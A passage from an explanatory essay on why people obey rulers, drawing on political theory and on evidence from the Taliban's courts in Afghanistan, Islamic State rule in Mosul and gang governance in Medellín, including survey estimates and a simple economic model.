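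Greif and Rubin (2022), in *Political Legitimacy in Historical Political Economy*, argue that legitimacy is most useful when coercion is least effective, such as during an invasion. A threat to punish someone next year means little if the ruler may be gone by then. They add that a ruler can benefit even if many people privately doubt the ruler's right to rule, as long as they think others believe in it.

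The evidence for these effects comes mostly from established states. Levi, Sacks and Tyler used a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries and found that those who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, courts and tax department. Levi later acknowledged that the survey did not measure whether people actually complied. In research on American policing, Tyler (2015) reports that perceived legitimacy affects compliance and cooperation at least as much as the perceived risk of punishment. Neither finding shows that legitimacy would matter as much in a village where a rival group kills people for paying the ruler's tax.

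### Four people who obey

The four people below all obey the ruler, but their responses to two changes would distinguish them. In the first, the ruler stops enforcing its rules for a month but may return. In the second, a rival offers the same taxes, services and protection, and people can switch sides safely.

| Person | Main reason for obeying | If enforcement lapses for a month | If a rival offers equal terms |
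|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper who pays a gang's tax | Fear | Stops paying, unless the gang is likely to return and demand arrears | Pays whichever group comes to collect |
| Farmer whose land title rests on a rebel verdict | Vested interest | Keeps obeying and wants the rebels back | Stays with the rebels unless the rival will honour the title |
| Believer in the ruler's cause | Legitimacy | Keeps obeying | Refuses |
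| Patient whose medicine has one supplier | Dependence | Keeps collecting the medicine but may ignore other rules | Changes supplier or uses both |

The shopkeeper's response depends on how long the lapse seems likely to last. A shopkeeper who expects the gang back in a month may keep paying or put the money aside. In early 1949, near the end of the Greek Civil War, a British military attaché reported that villagers in former rebel areas were surly and suspicious when government troops arrived, but began to cooperate once they realised the troops meant to stay.

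The lapse threatens the farmer because the person who lost the case may try to take back the land. A rival's promise to honour the verdict may not reassure the farmer, especially if the loser is the rival's friend. But if the promise is credible, the farmer no longer has a special reason to prefer the rebels. A government could weaken the rebels' hold on such people by recognising some of the rebel courts' decisions. War can also make the land less valuable. In the Mekong Delta, the Viet Cong gave peasants land that wealthier families had abandoned, but the fighting made much of it dangerous and unprofitable to farm.

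People who approve of their rulers are the most reliable of the four groups, but there may be very few of them. Kenneth Matthews, a BBC correspondent whom Communist rebels kidnapped in Greece in 1948, thought that no more than 1 per cent of the people in rebel territory favoured the rebels. He also thought that most would settle down under rebel rule if they expected it to last. This is only one captive's impression, but if he was right, almost everyone could comply while hardly anyone approved.

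The patient's need for medicine does not by itself produce obedience. If the supplier serves everyone, the patient can ignore the curfew and still collect the prescription. Dependence gives the ruler power only if the ruler can refuse to supply people who disobey, or if people think resisting would interrupt the supply. A second supplier would end the patient's dependence, but a second gang would do little for the shopkeeper. The patient's case is the closest to that of someone who relied on essential systems run by an AI ruler.

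Most people have several of these reasons at once, and researchers can rarely arrange either change. Levi cites Timur Kuran's argument that a regime's perceived legitimacy becomes apparent only when people are overthrowing it. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because people also desert a regime when they expect it to lose. A Taliban fighter who changed sides in 2001 said he had joined the Taliban because they were stronger, and was joining their opponents, the Northern Alliance, "because they are stronger now". He may never have thought the Taliban were legitimate, so his desertion does not show that they had lost legitimacy in his eyes.

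### Does protection give a ruler the right to rule?

So far, legitimacy has meant what people believe about a ruler. Whether a ruler has a moral right to obedience is a separate question, because people can sincerely believe in the authority of a cruel government.

The best-known argument that protection creates such a right comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, published in 1651 after years of civil war in England. Hobbes thought that people would live in constant fear of violent death without a common power to keep order, so they have reason to accept a sovereign and owe it obedience for as long as it can protect them. He applied this even to a conqueror, because he considered a promise to obey in exchange for one's life binding. As Greif and Rubin summarise his view, any ruler who can provide basic safety is legitimate. They add that most later writers have thought safety is not enough.

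The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason why it is insufficient. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. He calls this domination. His example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never beat the slave or give an unwelcome order, but the slave still depends on the master's goodwill and has reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

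Predictable rules relieve some of the slave's anxiety but do not end the domination if the master can change them whenever he likes. On Pettit's view, even a ruler that judges every case fairly has no moral right to rule if its subjects cannot control it. This objection does not contradict Kilcullen's prediction, since people may reliably obey a ruler that dominates them.

A Hobbesian can reply that any power strong enough to protect people from armed groups is also strong enough to mistreat them. Limiting that power requires another power, which someone would then have to limit. People in a war zone may have to choose between one master and several, and several can be worse, especially if each punishes people for obeying the others. The ruler may also have selfish reasons for restraint. Rasmusen (2000) argues that a ruler with the power to tax benefits when his subjects prosper, so he loses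 money by plundering them.

The reply gives people a good reason to obey a protector when the alternative is chaos, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ruler's right to remain unchecked. Courts, assemblies and organised citizens can share power without a stronger ruler above them. Rasmusen's restraint also works only while the ruler wants what its subjects produce. The lack of a safe alternative during a war does not entitle the ruler to stop people from building one. A patient whose supplier has never missed a delivery is still dominated, in Pettit's sense, if nobody could make the supplier resume deliveries after it decided to stop.

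## How the Taliban's wartime courts worked and what they changed

The Taliban's courts are a good test of Kilcullen's theory because Taliban and government judges competed for the same cases, often in the same district. In *How the Taliban Justice System Contributed to their Victory in Afghanistan*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), the social scientist Adam Baczko writes that legal disputes had multiplied during the twenty-three years of civil war before the American-led invasion of 2001. Communist officials, the Islamist commanders who overthrew them and then the Taliban had all claimed the right to judge, and their verdicts often contradicted one another.

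### A vineyard in Andar

In the 1950s, a family in Andar, a farming district in Ghazni province south-west of Kabul, sold land to another family. Decades later, the buyers' family claimed that the sale had included the adjoining vineyard, which the sellers' family denied. Grasse, Sexton and Wright (2024) report in *Courting Civilians During Conflict* that the dispute caused serious tension in the community, where people saw the buyers as troublemakers.

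One of the claimants went to the local Taliban judge, who issued a signed slip of paper ordering everyone involved to appear with their ownership documents. Two days later the judge ruled that the sale had not included the vineyard and that the court would hear no further claims from the buyers' family.

Ashley Jackson's *Life under the Taliban shadow government* (2018) describes the courts' usual procedure, drawing on interviews with 162 Taliban members, officials, aid workers and civilians. Where there was no permanent court, the person with a complaint took a letter to the Taliban's district governor, who summoned the other side. The governor might settle a small quarrel alone but sent for a judge in serious cases. The judge tried mediation first. If that failed, each side produced witnesses and a written account, village elders watched the hearing, and the judge decided. The loser could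 appeal to a provincial court and then to a supreme court in Pakistan, but few did, because they feared the consequences of challenging a Taliban verdict.

The Taliban could also make the losing side obey a ruling. In Ghaziabad, another rural district, two families' quarrel over a forest had kept a village in constant insecurity. The families had already gone to arbitration, but the losing family broke the ruling and went unpunished. Taliban judges then decided the case and threatened arson if either family disobeyed. Baczko and Antonio Giustozzi found, as Grasse and colleagues recount, that even villagers with little sympathy for the Taliban approved.

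Most of those villagers had no stake in who got the trees and were glad the feud was over. Their reaction fits Kilcullen's view that people care more about reliable enforcement than about the content of a rule, but a family that had just lost a forest had more reason to care about the content.

### Judges who moved from district to district

In *One Land, Two Rules (7)*, Fazl Rahman Muzhary traces how the Taliban built a court system in Andar. From about 2004 they sent people with disputes to influential local religious figures, and Taliban fighters enforced the decisions. The hardest cases went to the movement's leadership council in Quetta, Pakistan. From 2009 the Taliban had enough judges of their own to settle most disputes locally. Jackson cites an estimate of 500 Taliban judges across Afghanistan by 2010.

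As the system grew, the Taliban brought in judges from outside the district and rotated them around the country to make them harder to bribe or win over. People were therefore willing to bring their cases to a judge who, unlike Deioces, was not a neighbour. Still, these judges were Afghan or Afghan-trained religious scholars who knew rural customs, so they were hardly cultural outsiders.

Most of the judges had studied at Deobandi madrasas, religious schools in Afghanistan and Pakistan that follow a conservative South Asian branch of Sunni Islam. Baczko argues in the SSRC essay that this meant the courts took few resources to set up, because the Taliban did not have to train specialists or write a legal code. The judges had spent about ten years learning the same case law, so their verdicts were fairly consistent. They had also qualified at schools that were formally independent of the Taliban,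 which made it easier for people to accept them as judges during the war.

The judges said they applied Sharia, or Islamic law, using the Quran and the recorded sayings and practice of the Prophet. In the cases they described to Jackson, local custom, common sense and political judgement also mattered. One judge said that a murder victim's family had the right to insist on an execution, but that he urged families to forgive because the murderer's relatives would otherwise want revenge.

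Religion also made it easier to accept losing a case. Grasse and colleagues quote a man who lost his and said he was not upset with the judges, because "they judge according to the Sharia, and I cannot oppose the Sharia". He may have meant it, but someone living among Taliban fighters also had good reason to say it even if he didn't.

The judges avoided courtrooms and robes, which might attract an air strike. They blended in with villagers and held hearings much as elders did. But Sahil Afghan's *Living with the Taleban (1)*, a study of Andar district based on interviews there, reports that in 2020 the court was the only part of the Taliban's district government with a fixed office. People reached the other officials by telephone or by finding out which mosque they were visiting.

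### Rivals in the state and the village

Government courts charged fees, and people often had to pay bribes and travel to a distant town. Foreign advisers had shaped much of the courts' procedure, which was unfamiliar to villagers. Some cases in the backlog dated from the 1980s. A Taliban judge, by contrast, might come after a single phone call. People told Jackson that some judges arrived by motorbike within hours and settled the dispute by the end of the day.

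Village mediation was familiar too. Elders could settle a quarrel if both sides wanted a settlement, but they could not force a loser to comply, as the Ghaziabad families had found. Western governments tried to strengthen these councils, known as jirgas or shuras, but made matters worse. A United Nations official told Baczko in 2010 that Paktya province alone had four kinds of jirga for private disputes, run by the American aid agency, American special forces, the provincial governor and the district authorities. Afghan Eye's *How the Taliban Won?* (2023), a review of Baczko's book on the courts, explains that people who disliked one council's decision could go to another.

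This strongly supports the part of Kilcullen's theory about predictability. Each council may have been fair, but a favourable ruling offered little security if a neighbour could get a different one the following week. The Taliban did better with fewer resources, partly because they offered a single hierarchy.

John Sopko, the American official who oversaw spending on Afghan reconstruction, told Congress in 2020 that he hated the Taliban's justice but that the average Afghan found it better than the government's. Three Afghans he worked with had advised their own families to use the Taliban's courts.

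However, the Taliban did not compete fairly. Andar had a government judge and a working prosecutor's office from about 2002, and people took land disputes there. Muzhary reports that the Taliban attacked judges and prosecutors as they expanded, and that the office could no longer function after 2007. Jackson and Weigand (2020) found in *Rebel rule of law* that the Taliban also used their courts to push aside customary mediation in the west and north-west of the country. Some people chose Taliban judges because they were better, but others went to them because the Taliban had removed the alternatives.

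Taliban judges also sometimes imposed disproportionate punishments. Abdul, a teenager in Helmand, accidentally broke another boy's arm while they were playing. The injured boy's parents asked the Taliban to make Abdul's family pay the medical bills, and the judge jailed Abdul. Taliban jails were frequent targets for air strikes, and the injured boy's parents were so alarmed that they begged for Abdul's release and paid the fine themselves, even though the money was owed to them. Jackson found that where a district kept changing hands, losers often had their cases tried again, so verdicts could be short-lived.

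### Schools and clinics that other people paid for

A Taliban judge needed little more than a motorbike and a phone, but schools and hospitals were expensive. The Taliban's first dealings with them were violent. In their 2006 code of conduct, they ordered fighters to warn teachers who worked for the government and beat them if they kept working for it. In 2007, according to one account that Jackson cites, the Taliban promised to set up their own school system and kidnapped medical workers for a health service separate from the state's.

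The Taliban soon found it easier to take over existing services. By 2009 the code no longer authorised attacks on schools. In the following years the government and its foreign donors kept paying for teachers, textbooks and medicine, while the Taliban decided who could teach and what they taught. Taliban monitors checked attendance registers alongside government officials, who docked the pay of absent staff. In February 2018 the Taliban and the education ministry's office in Helmand signed a ten-point agreement on reopening schools and penalising absent teachers. By 2019 Andar had 42 schools and 11 health centres, and the Taliban controlled all of them without funding any. They collected taxes there, but Sahil Afghan reports that almost none of the money went to education, health or infrastructure.

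Most of the people Jackson interviewed thought the Taliban had improved how government schools were run. That was partly because the schools had been so badly run before. By one count, one in twelve existed only on paper. But Jackson could find no girls' secondary school open in areas of heavy Taliban influence.

The Taliban gained this power because they could stop services, which took far less skill than providing them. In 2017 they demanded better healthcare for their areas in at least 14 provinces. Aid agencies and officials in Kunduz settled quickly, but clinics closed for 45 days in Laghman and for three months in Uruzgan during negotiations. The Taliban also collected most of the state electricity company's bills in at least seven provinces. An employee told Jackson that the Taliban would "blow something up" if engineers were slow to make a repair the group wanted.

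### Whether governing came before control

Jackson concludes that "governance does not come after the capture of territory, but precedes it". In Kunduz City, which the government officially held, she saw Taliban notices in the bazaar and receipts for Taliban taxes. A private university there had hung a curtain between male and female students after the Taliban demanded it. Government police staffed some checkpoints until about four in the afternoon, and Taliban fighters then took over until morning.

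This is closer than it seems to Kalyvas's argument that control comes first and cooperation follows. The Taliban could tax people in Kunduz City and judge their disputes without holding the city, but only because they could already find and punish people who lived there. Jackson herself describes "atmospheric coercion, punctuated by occasional violence".

The sequence in Andar supports this reading, since the courts came some years after the first killings but long before the final conquest. The insurgents began organising around 2003 and were soon killing people who worked with the government. They largely held the countryside by 2006 or 2007, started mobile courts in 2009, and captured the district centre in October 2018.

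Three years of mobile courts did not secure the district's loyalty either. In 2012 some fighters in Andar turned on the Taliban, and their uprising took outright control of 46 of the district's 480 villages, according to Afghanistan Analysts Network's *Uprising, ALP and Taleban in Andar*. Its most immediate effect was to reopen schools that the Taliban had closed in retaliation for a government ban on unregistered motorcycles. But many of the rebels had a background in a rival Islamist party, so the uprising was not only about schools.

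### Comparing districts with and without courts

Taliban judges tended to go where the Taliban were already strong, so Grasse and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the courts from the effect of Taliban control by following districts over time.

A team of field researchers located the courts by asking both Taliban officials and local elders in 2011, and updated the list in 2012 and 2013. The study measured public opinion with a household survey that NATO commissioned from an Afghan company every quarter between late 2008 and May 2014. Records of violence came from the international forces and from an office that advised aid agencies on security.

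The method, trajectory balancing, combines districts without courts into a comparison group whose past resembles that of the districts that got them. Suppose that in the districts that got courts, the share of people willing to use a state court was 50 per cent, then 48, then 46 in the three years before the judges came. Even if no single district without a court followed that path, an average of two might. If one went from 54 to 50 to 46 and another stayed at 46, their average would be 50, 48 and 46. If that average is 45 per cent the next year and the share in the court districts has dropped to 38, the estimated effect of the courts is a 7-point drop. The real calculation uses many districts, weighted so that their average matches the earlier path of the court districts.

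The table below gives the main estimates. For the survey questions, the last column gives the average across the districts analysed, and for violence, it gives the average in districts without courts.

| Outcome | Estimated change after courts arrived | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a dispute to a state court | −7.2 points | 46% |
| Think a Taliban return would be good for the country | +5.1 points | 21% |
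| Say the government has more local influence than its opponents | −7.4 points | 71% |
| Roadside-bomb incidents, per district per year | +7.8 | 11.6 |
| Other insurgent incidents, per district per year | +11.5 | 16.4 |
| Chance of at least one violent civilian dispute in a year | −9 points | 47% |
| Chance of at least one violent property dispute in a year | −6 points | 15% |
| Chance of at least one recorded case of insurgents intimidating civilians in a year | +15 points | 25% |

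The article's introduction gives the first two results as a 15 per cent decline and a 23 per cent increase. These are the same changes expressed as a share of the average. 7.2 points is just under 16 per cent of 46, and 5.1 points is about 24 per cent of 21. The small differences are probably due to rounding. Readers who mistook the percentages for percentage points would think the Taliban's courts had changed opinion of state courts about twice as much as they did, and opinion of a Taliban return more than four times as much. Even with the increase, only about a quarter of people said a Taliban return would be good for Afghanistan.

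The Taliban drew most of their members from the Pashtun ethnic group, but the estimated effects were similar for Pashtuns and other Afghans. Ethnic loyalty is therefore unlikely to explain the effects.

Attacks increased more than opinion changed. The first two rows on violence show increases of nearly 70 per cent over the average in districts without courts. Military records also show about 34 extra direct-fire attacks per district per year, in which insurgents shoot at close range, against an average of 14 in districts without courts. The estimate of 34 is very imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 64. Comparing against districts without courts also exaggerates the change, because those districts were generally much quieter.

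### Fewer feuds and more intimidation

Violent disputes between civilians became less common after the judges arrived, and much of the decline was in disputes over land. The rate of other crimes, including robbery, burglary and murder, did not change. Grasse and colleagues take this as a sign that the fall in disputes was real, because if people had merely stopped reporting violence, they would have reported fewer of these crimes too. It also suggests that the courts themselves had some effect, because an influx of armed men alone might have reduced robbery as well as disputes.

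But the result fits poorly with a broad version of Kilcullen's theory. If the courts had created general order, robbery and murder should have fallen too. The courts seem to have provided only a way to end property disputes.

That alone could give people a vested interest in the Taliban. The family that won the Andar vineyard had reason to fear a government return. Neighbours who only wanted the quarrel to stay settled had some reason to fear it too, though less. Grasse and colleagues point out that a road would not have this effect, since the government could take over its maintenance without interrupting anyone's journey. But it could not credibly promise to honour every rebel verdict.

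The increase in intimidation seems to contradict the idea that people found Taliban rule fair. In the military records, intimidation means threats or violence against civilians because of their links to a group, and killing informers is the leading example. Grasse and colleagues argue that trials can make this kind of violence more effective, because people who can prove their innocence have more reason not to inform. Suppose that rebels act on rumour, so that a villager who never talks to the army has a 10 per cent chance of being killed as a suspected informer, and one who does talk has a 12 per cent chance. Informing adds only two percentage points to the risk, and it might help to drive the rebels out. If a court clears most innocent people, the risk for a villager who never talks might fall to 1 per cent. Informing then adds eleven points, although the rebels are no harsher towards informers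 than before.

The Irish Republican Army used courts-martial for the same purpose. Its members feared false accusations so much that some thought they would be safer working for a government victory. Giving them a chance to contest the charge helped keep them loyal.

How well this worked in Afghanistan depends on whether people trusted the trials. Jackson found that the Taliban's military commission and intelligence department handled spying cases instead of the ordinary courts, and that people thought far less of these proceedings than of the land courts. By 2018 the Taliban had tightened the rules, so that an execution normally required several witnesses and the provincial governor's approval. They also pressed suspects to confess, and in Kunduz they used mosques to broadcast the confessions of people they had executed, after Friday prayers. That would deter informers, but it would do little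 to convince innocent people that they would get a fair hearing.

Land courts could still have helped the Taliban find informers, because judges and their agents heard a lot about village affairs while investigating cases. Baczko and Giustozzi describe judges who turned up uninvited to ask about a particular dispute.

### Whether the courts stopped people informing

Grasse and colleagues suspect that attacks increased because fewer people warned the army about bombs. The evidence for this link is weaker than for the others. Starting late in the period, survey interviewers asked 62,199 people whether they would report a bomb if they knew where it was. Those who would take a dispute to a government court were about 14 percentage points more likely to say yes than others in the same district. But people who trust the government would probably do both, whether or not the Taliban had a court nearby.

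The survey did not include the question before the courts arrived, so nobody can tell whether the answers changed afterwards. The researchers acknowledge this in the article, but in their summary for a general audience, *Providing Rural Justice Aided Taliban's Takeover of Afghanistan* (The Diplomat, 2024), they write more confidently that people who had seen Taliban justice were less likely to call in tips.

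They also looked for an increase in Taliban recruitment and found no consistent one. Joining an insurgency is much more demanding than keeping quiet, so the courts could plausibly have encouraged people to keep quiet without leading more of them to join. However, recruitment usually happens out of sight, and the military records may have missed most of it.

### Fear, selection and timing

Intimidation rose when the courts came, so some respondents may have praised the Taliban out of fear that it would find out what they had said. Grasse and colleagues found no change in how many people refused to answer the sensitive questions. They also got the same results when they kept only respondents who said they felt very comfortable during the interview.

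These checks help, but frightened people may also say that they are comfortable. Others may have been afraid to admit sympathy for the Taliban in a survey that NATO paid for. A steady bias of either kind would matter little, because the estimates measure change. Fear distorts them only if it grew when the judges arrived, and the intimidation figures suggest that it did. Even truthful answers about the state courts could reflect fear. A farmer might think a government judge fairer but avoid one because the Taliban were watching the road.

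The selection of districts is a more serious problem. The researchers tested their method by pretending that the courts had arrived in 2010 or 2011, before most of them did. Only two of thirty comparisons showed a significant difference, about what chance would produce. The results also held after the researchers adjusted for signs of earlier Taliban control, such as whether survey teams could reach a district and whether it had a military base.

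Those tests deal with differences that existed before the judges came, but they cannot rule out the effects of something else that changed at the same time. A Taliban commander might have sent a judge and two hundred extra fighters into a district in the same month, and the fighters alone could have increased attacks, frightened civilians and made the government look weak. The fall in land disputes is harder to explain this way, so it is the most convincing evidence that the courts mattered, while the rise in attacks is the least convincing.

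The Taliban withdrew a few courts because their Quetta and Peshawar branches disagreed over territory, which had little to do with local opinion. With more such withdrawals, researchers could have checked whether support for the Taliban fell again when the judges left. That would have been a better test than any comparison of places the Taliban chose for courts.

### How far the courts explain the victory of 2021

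Baczko writes that the Taliban took power by force but also won the war through their courts, which made them look like a state to many Afghans. In the same essay, he says the courts' political and strategic effect is difficult to assess, but he points to signs that they helped the movement spread into regions that had been hostile to it.

The statistical evidence on the courts ends in 2013 and the evidence on public opinion ends in May 2014, more than seven years before Kabul fell. It covers a period when tens of thousands of foreign troops were still in the country, and it cannot show why the Afghan army collapsed in 2021. American withdrawal, havens in Pakistan and a government that depended on foreign support are more direct explanations. Grasse and colleagues note that the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg found no link between having rebel courts and winning across civil wars generally. More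 than half of the civil wars between 1945 and 2012 had at least one rebel group with some kind of law or courts, and many of those groups lost.

The courts may better explain why so few Afghans fought to stop the Taliban. American intelligence had expected the government to last six to twelve months after the withdrawal, but it fell almost at once. Grasse and colleagues argue in The Diplomat that years of Taliban justice had given people some evidence that government would continue under the Taliban. They cite survey experiments from late 2020 in which more than 60 per cent of Afghans supported peace and were indifferent to the Taliban being in control. But after four decades of war, many people might have accepted almost any victor that could end the fighting, whether or not it ran courts.

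Indifference is also very different from approval. When Jackson asked civilians whether they supported the Taliban or the government, most were confused by the question or hostile to it. Ali Ahmad Alizai, a farmer in a Taliban-held part of Helmand, had to give fighters food and part of his harvest whenever they came to the door. "We have some security, but no freedom," he said in 2019, in Dawn's *The Taliban have not changed, warn Afghans living under their rule*.

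## Does better governance win people over? Evidence from Mosul, Medellín and aid programmes

The Taliban chose which districts got their courts, which made the courts' effects hard to isolate. Researchers could isolate the effects of governance more easily in two other cases. In Medellín, a change to the city's map left some streets closer to the police than others, and in rural Afghanistan a random draw decided which villages got a government aid programme first. Mosul had no similar division, but its residents lived under two rulers in quick succession and could compare them.

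### Staying in Mosul

Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014 and held it for about three years. Although the group was notorious for its violence and let people move in and out of the city in the first months, three-quarters of the population was still there after eight months, according to The World's *Civilian decisions in conflict* (2020).

The political scientist Mara Revkin wanted to know why some people stayed in Mosul under Islamic State while others left. After Iraqi forces retook the city, she interviewed residents and surveyed about 1,400 of them door to door, comparing people who had stayed with people who had left and come back. In *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule*, Revkin (2021) found that those who thought governance had improved under Islamic State were more likely to have stayed than those who saw no change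 or a decline. She claims only "some" support for her theory that rebels and states compete through the quality of their rule. Her comparison is descriptive, so it can't establish that a good opinion of the new rulers caused anyone to stay.

Most of the leavers in Revkin's sample went after the start of 2015, when Islamic State had already ruled for six months. The World reports that many had waited to see what life under the group would be like. One school administrator who stayed told Revkin that in the first six months "Mosul was the cleanest I had ever seen it". Stayers were more likely than leavers to say that Islamic State's taxes and services were fairer than the Iraqi government's had been.

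*Experts weigh in*, a 2015 Brookings Institution commentary by McCants and Revkin, quoted a resident who recalled bombings and assassinations almost every day before Islamic State came. The group's first priorities in captured territory were security, water and electricity. Its police went after thieves, murderers and drug dealers, and at first its preachers only advised people to give up smoking and drinking. Many Sunnis in Mosul also resented the Shia-led government in Baghdad, so Islamic State did not have to govern very well to compare favourably. This fits Kilcullen's view that people judge a ruler against its rivals.

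By late 2015 residents sounded much less satisfied, although Revkin saw no clear sign that services had deteriorated. Islamic State had started charging heavy taxes and fees for things it had first provided free, and its punishments had become harsher. Airstrikes were also making the city more dangerous. Revkin suggested that people had got used to the lenient early months and now compared the group with those months rather than with the Iraqi government. If she was right, a ruler can lose the support it gained by restoring order even while that order continues. But she relied on scattered quotations from a city where speaking freely could be fatal, and she acknowledged that they did not prove opinion had shifted.

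Not every service improved. *Living in Mosul during the time of ISIS and the military liberation* reports a survey of households that stayed in the city throughout ISIS rule and the fighting that ended it. In June 2014, 915 of their 1,139 school-age children were in school, but only 28 attended any school afterwards. Although these families stayed, almost none used ISIS's schools, either because the schools had closed or because parents kept their children at home.

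### Why staying says little about support

A family might stay to guard its house, to look after a grandparent or because it could not afford to leave. Revkin lists money, social networks, family structure, information, perceived threats and ideology among the factors that influenced the decision. Almost everyone who left cited fear of Islamic State, but many who stayed were also afraid and thought leaving was riskier. Others expected the group to collapse within months and decided to wait.

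Even if people who think governance has improved are more likely to stay, most of those who stay may see no improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that 400 of 1,000 residents think the new ruler governs better than the old one, and that 85 per cent of them stay, compared with 68 per cent of the other 600. Of the 748 people who stay, 408 see no improvement.

With the same numbers, departures can also make a ruler look more popular. Before anyone leaves, 40 per cent of residents think governance has improved. Afterwards, 45 per cent of those remaining think so, although nobody has changed their mind. McCants and Revkin thought something like this had happened in Mosul, where as many as 500,000 of an estimated 1.7 million people fled when Islamic State arrived.

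A survey done after the war also misses everyone who never returned. These people may have disliked Islamic State more than the leavers who came back, so the survey may understate the difference in opinion between stayers and leavers. Memory could bias the answers the other way, since someone who stayed to protect a shop may later prefer to remember that the streets were clean. Stayers also had reason to hide any approval of Islamic State, because the Iraqi government was punishing alleged sympathisers.

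Even honest approval of the Islamic State's services did not make people loyal. In a Mosul survey reported in *How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State*, the vast majority of respondents said the group had improved governance in some respects, yet as many as 83 per cent said they had resisted it in some everyday way.

### Two authorities on the same street

Residents of Medellín, Colombia's second-largest city, can often choose whether to call the police or the local gang about a problem, whereas people in Mosul could only live under Islamic State or leave. Medellín has more than 350 small gangs, known as combos, which typically have 15 to 40 paid members each and are present in almost every low- and middle-income neighbourhood. They make most of their money from selling drugs, but many also stop fights, settle quarrels between neighbours, punish thieves and collect debts. They do this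 alongside a city government that is well funded and fairly professional.

For *Gang rule*, published in The Review of Economic Studies in 2025, Blattman, Duncan and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups, about half of whom were in prison, as well as residents, officials and police officers. In 2019 they surveyed nearly 7,000 residents and businesses, asking how often the state and the local gang, or combo, responded to 17 common problems. They scored the answers 0 for "never", 0.33 for "occasionally", 0.66 for "frequently" and 1 for "always".

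The state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34. Residents thought the state was better at dealing with noisy neighbours, while combos did much better when somebody refused to pay a large debt. In 31 per cent of neighbourhoods, the combo was more responsive overall than the state. Combos were also generally easier to reach and quicker to arrive, because their members live nearby and city offices close at night and on Colombia's many public holidays.

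Many combos charge a weekly security fee, which locals call a *vacuna*, or vaccine. Among businesses, 89 per cent disapproved of the fees, but only 27 per cent considered them too high. Municipal taxes took about twice as large a share of profits, and 54 per cent considered those too high. About half of respondents expected threats or assault if they refused to pay the combo, while the others expected it only to stop protecting them. Only 46 per cent agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its combo, and some feared what might follow if it left.

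Some combos openly decide disputes in favour of whoever hires them or has the best connections, and residents have little means of holding them to account. People use them anyway, which is awkward for Kilcullen's theory because these combos are not consistent in his sense. Perhaps people value the near certainty that somebody will come and that the decision will stick, even if they can't be sure it will be fair.

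### Why a gang might govern more when police come closer

Scholars have usually attributed gang rule to weak states. If people want protection and the government doesn't provide it, a gang can sell it to them. On this view, better policing should drive gangs out of the business of selling protection.

Combo leaders, however, told Blattman and colleagues that they kept order partly to protect their drug sales. The police have less reason to visit a quiet street, and their visits can scare off customers or end in arrests. "If nothing bad happens, the police don't squeeze us," one member explained. Leaders also believed that residents they treated well would hide them and not inform on them.

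The researchers put both accounts into a model. Let *G* be the amount of protection the gang supplies and *S* the amount the state supplies. Residents will pay the gang a price of *a* − β*G* − γ*S* per unit. The price falls as either supplier offers more, and γ measures how far people regard state protection as a replacement for the gang's. If each unit costs the gang *c*, its profit is

(*a* − β*G* − γ*S* − *c*) × *G*.

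The gang earns most when *G* = (*a* − *c* − γ*S*) / 2β, so one more unit of state protection reduces the gang's supply by γ / 2β. This is the usual prediction that the state crowds the gang out.

Now suppose that the gang also has drug income worth π if it controls the block completely, and that it keeps a share of this income that depends on *G* and *S*. It keeps more when it governs more and less when the state does. The change in the gang's supply for one more unit of state protection becomes

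(λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ).

Here λ is the amount by which extra state presence raises the protective value of a little more gang rule. The term δ is the change in that protective value as the gang does more, and is negative if each additional effort achieves less than the one before. With β = 1 and γ = 0.4, a gang without drug income cuts its services by 0.2 units for every unit the state adds. If drug income makes λπ equal to 1 and δπ equal to −1, the same gang instead increases its services by 0.2 units. Whether gang and state rule are substitutes or complements depends largely on how much drug income the gang has to protect.

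The model shows that the leaders' explanation is coherent, but it is less useful for predicting where gangs will govern. In its simplest version, λ is positive only if the gang already supplies more governance than the state. Yet combos governed little before the 2000s, and in 2019 the state was more responsive than the combos in most neighbourhoods. These findings don't contradict the model, because the survey scores differ from the quantities it uses, but that difference also makes its main condition hard to check.

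### The borders of 1987

In 1987 Medellín's council divided six large administrative areas into sixteen smaller ones, called *comunas*. Police stations and the municipal offices that handle disputes served only their own comuna. A new border could therefore separate two neighbouring blocks that had shared a station, leaving one assigned to a station much further away. Schools, clinics and roads were unaffected, because the city organised them differently.

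The distance mattered more as the state grew. Medellín had 1.4 police officers per 1,000 residents in 1983 and 3.6 by 2017. Its inflation-adjusted security spending per person rose from about $2 to more than $50 over a similar period. Blattman and colleagues used the 2019 survey to compare pairs of blocks on either side of the new borders. For the median pair, the change in distance was about 400 metres.

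Residents of blocks that ended up 400 metres closer to the state reported 23 per cent more gang rule. This raises the survey average from 0.32 to about 0.40, or roughly a quarter of the way from "occasionally" to "frequently". They also found the gang about 17 per cent more accessible. Their reports of state services improved by about 11 per cent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Gangs responded most strongly in places well situated for the drug trade, such as those near wealthier districts, and almost not at all in the places least suited to it.

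Nobody recorded gang activity block by block in the 1980s, so the result depends on the assumption that the council did not draw its borders around gang territory. The researchers excluded borders that followed rivers and ridges, and the paired blocks differed on 2 of 17 characteristics, about as many as chance would produce. Many pairs also lay within a single combo's territory. Comparing those blocks shows where a gang concentrated its efforts, but not whether more policing would help or hinder a gang trying to hold a neighbourhood.

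The survey did not support the leaders' belief about loyalty. Across neighbourhoods, combos that governed more had more legitimacy, measured by questions about trust, fairness and satisfaction, and gang leaders might have noticed this correlation. But on blocks where proximity to the state had led a combo to govern more, its legitimacy was about the same as on the paired blocks. Near profitable drug markets, both the combo's legitimacy and the state's fell. Residents disliked the addicts and strangers that drug corners attracted, and the gang's work settling disputes did not make up for that.

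This is evidence against the idea that order wins people over, but weaker evidence than it first appears. The margin of error on the average estimate runs from a loss in legitimacy of about 0.09 to a gain of about 0.13, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leaders also said they wanted to keep residents from informing on them, not to earn their trust. A shopkeeper who distrusts the combo may still keep quiet, out of fear or because the police are slower to come.

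### When the city sent officials instead of police

An earlier version of *Gang rule* included what it described as the first gang-level field experiment. The city intensified its services in selected neighbourhoods for about two years, and the study found no decrease in gang rule.

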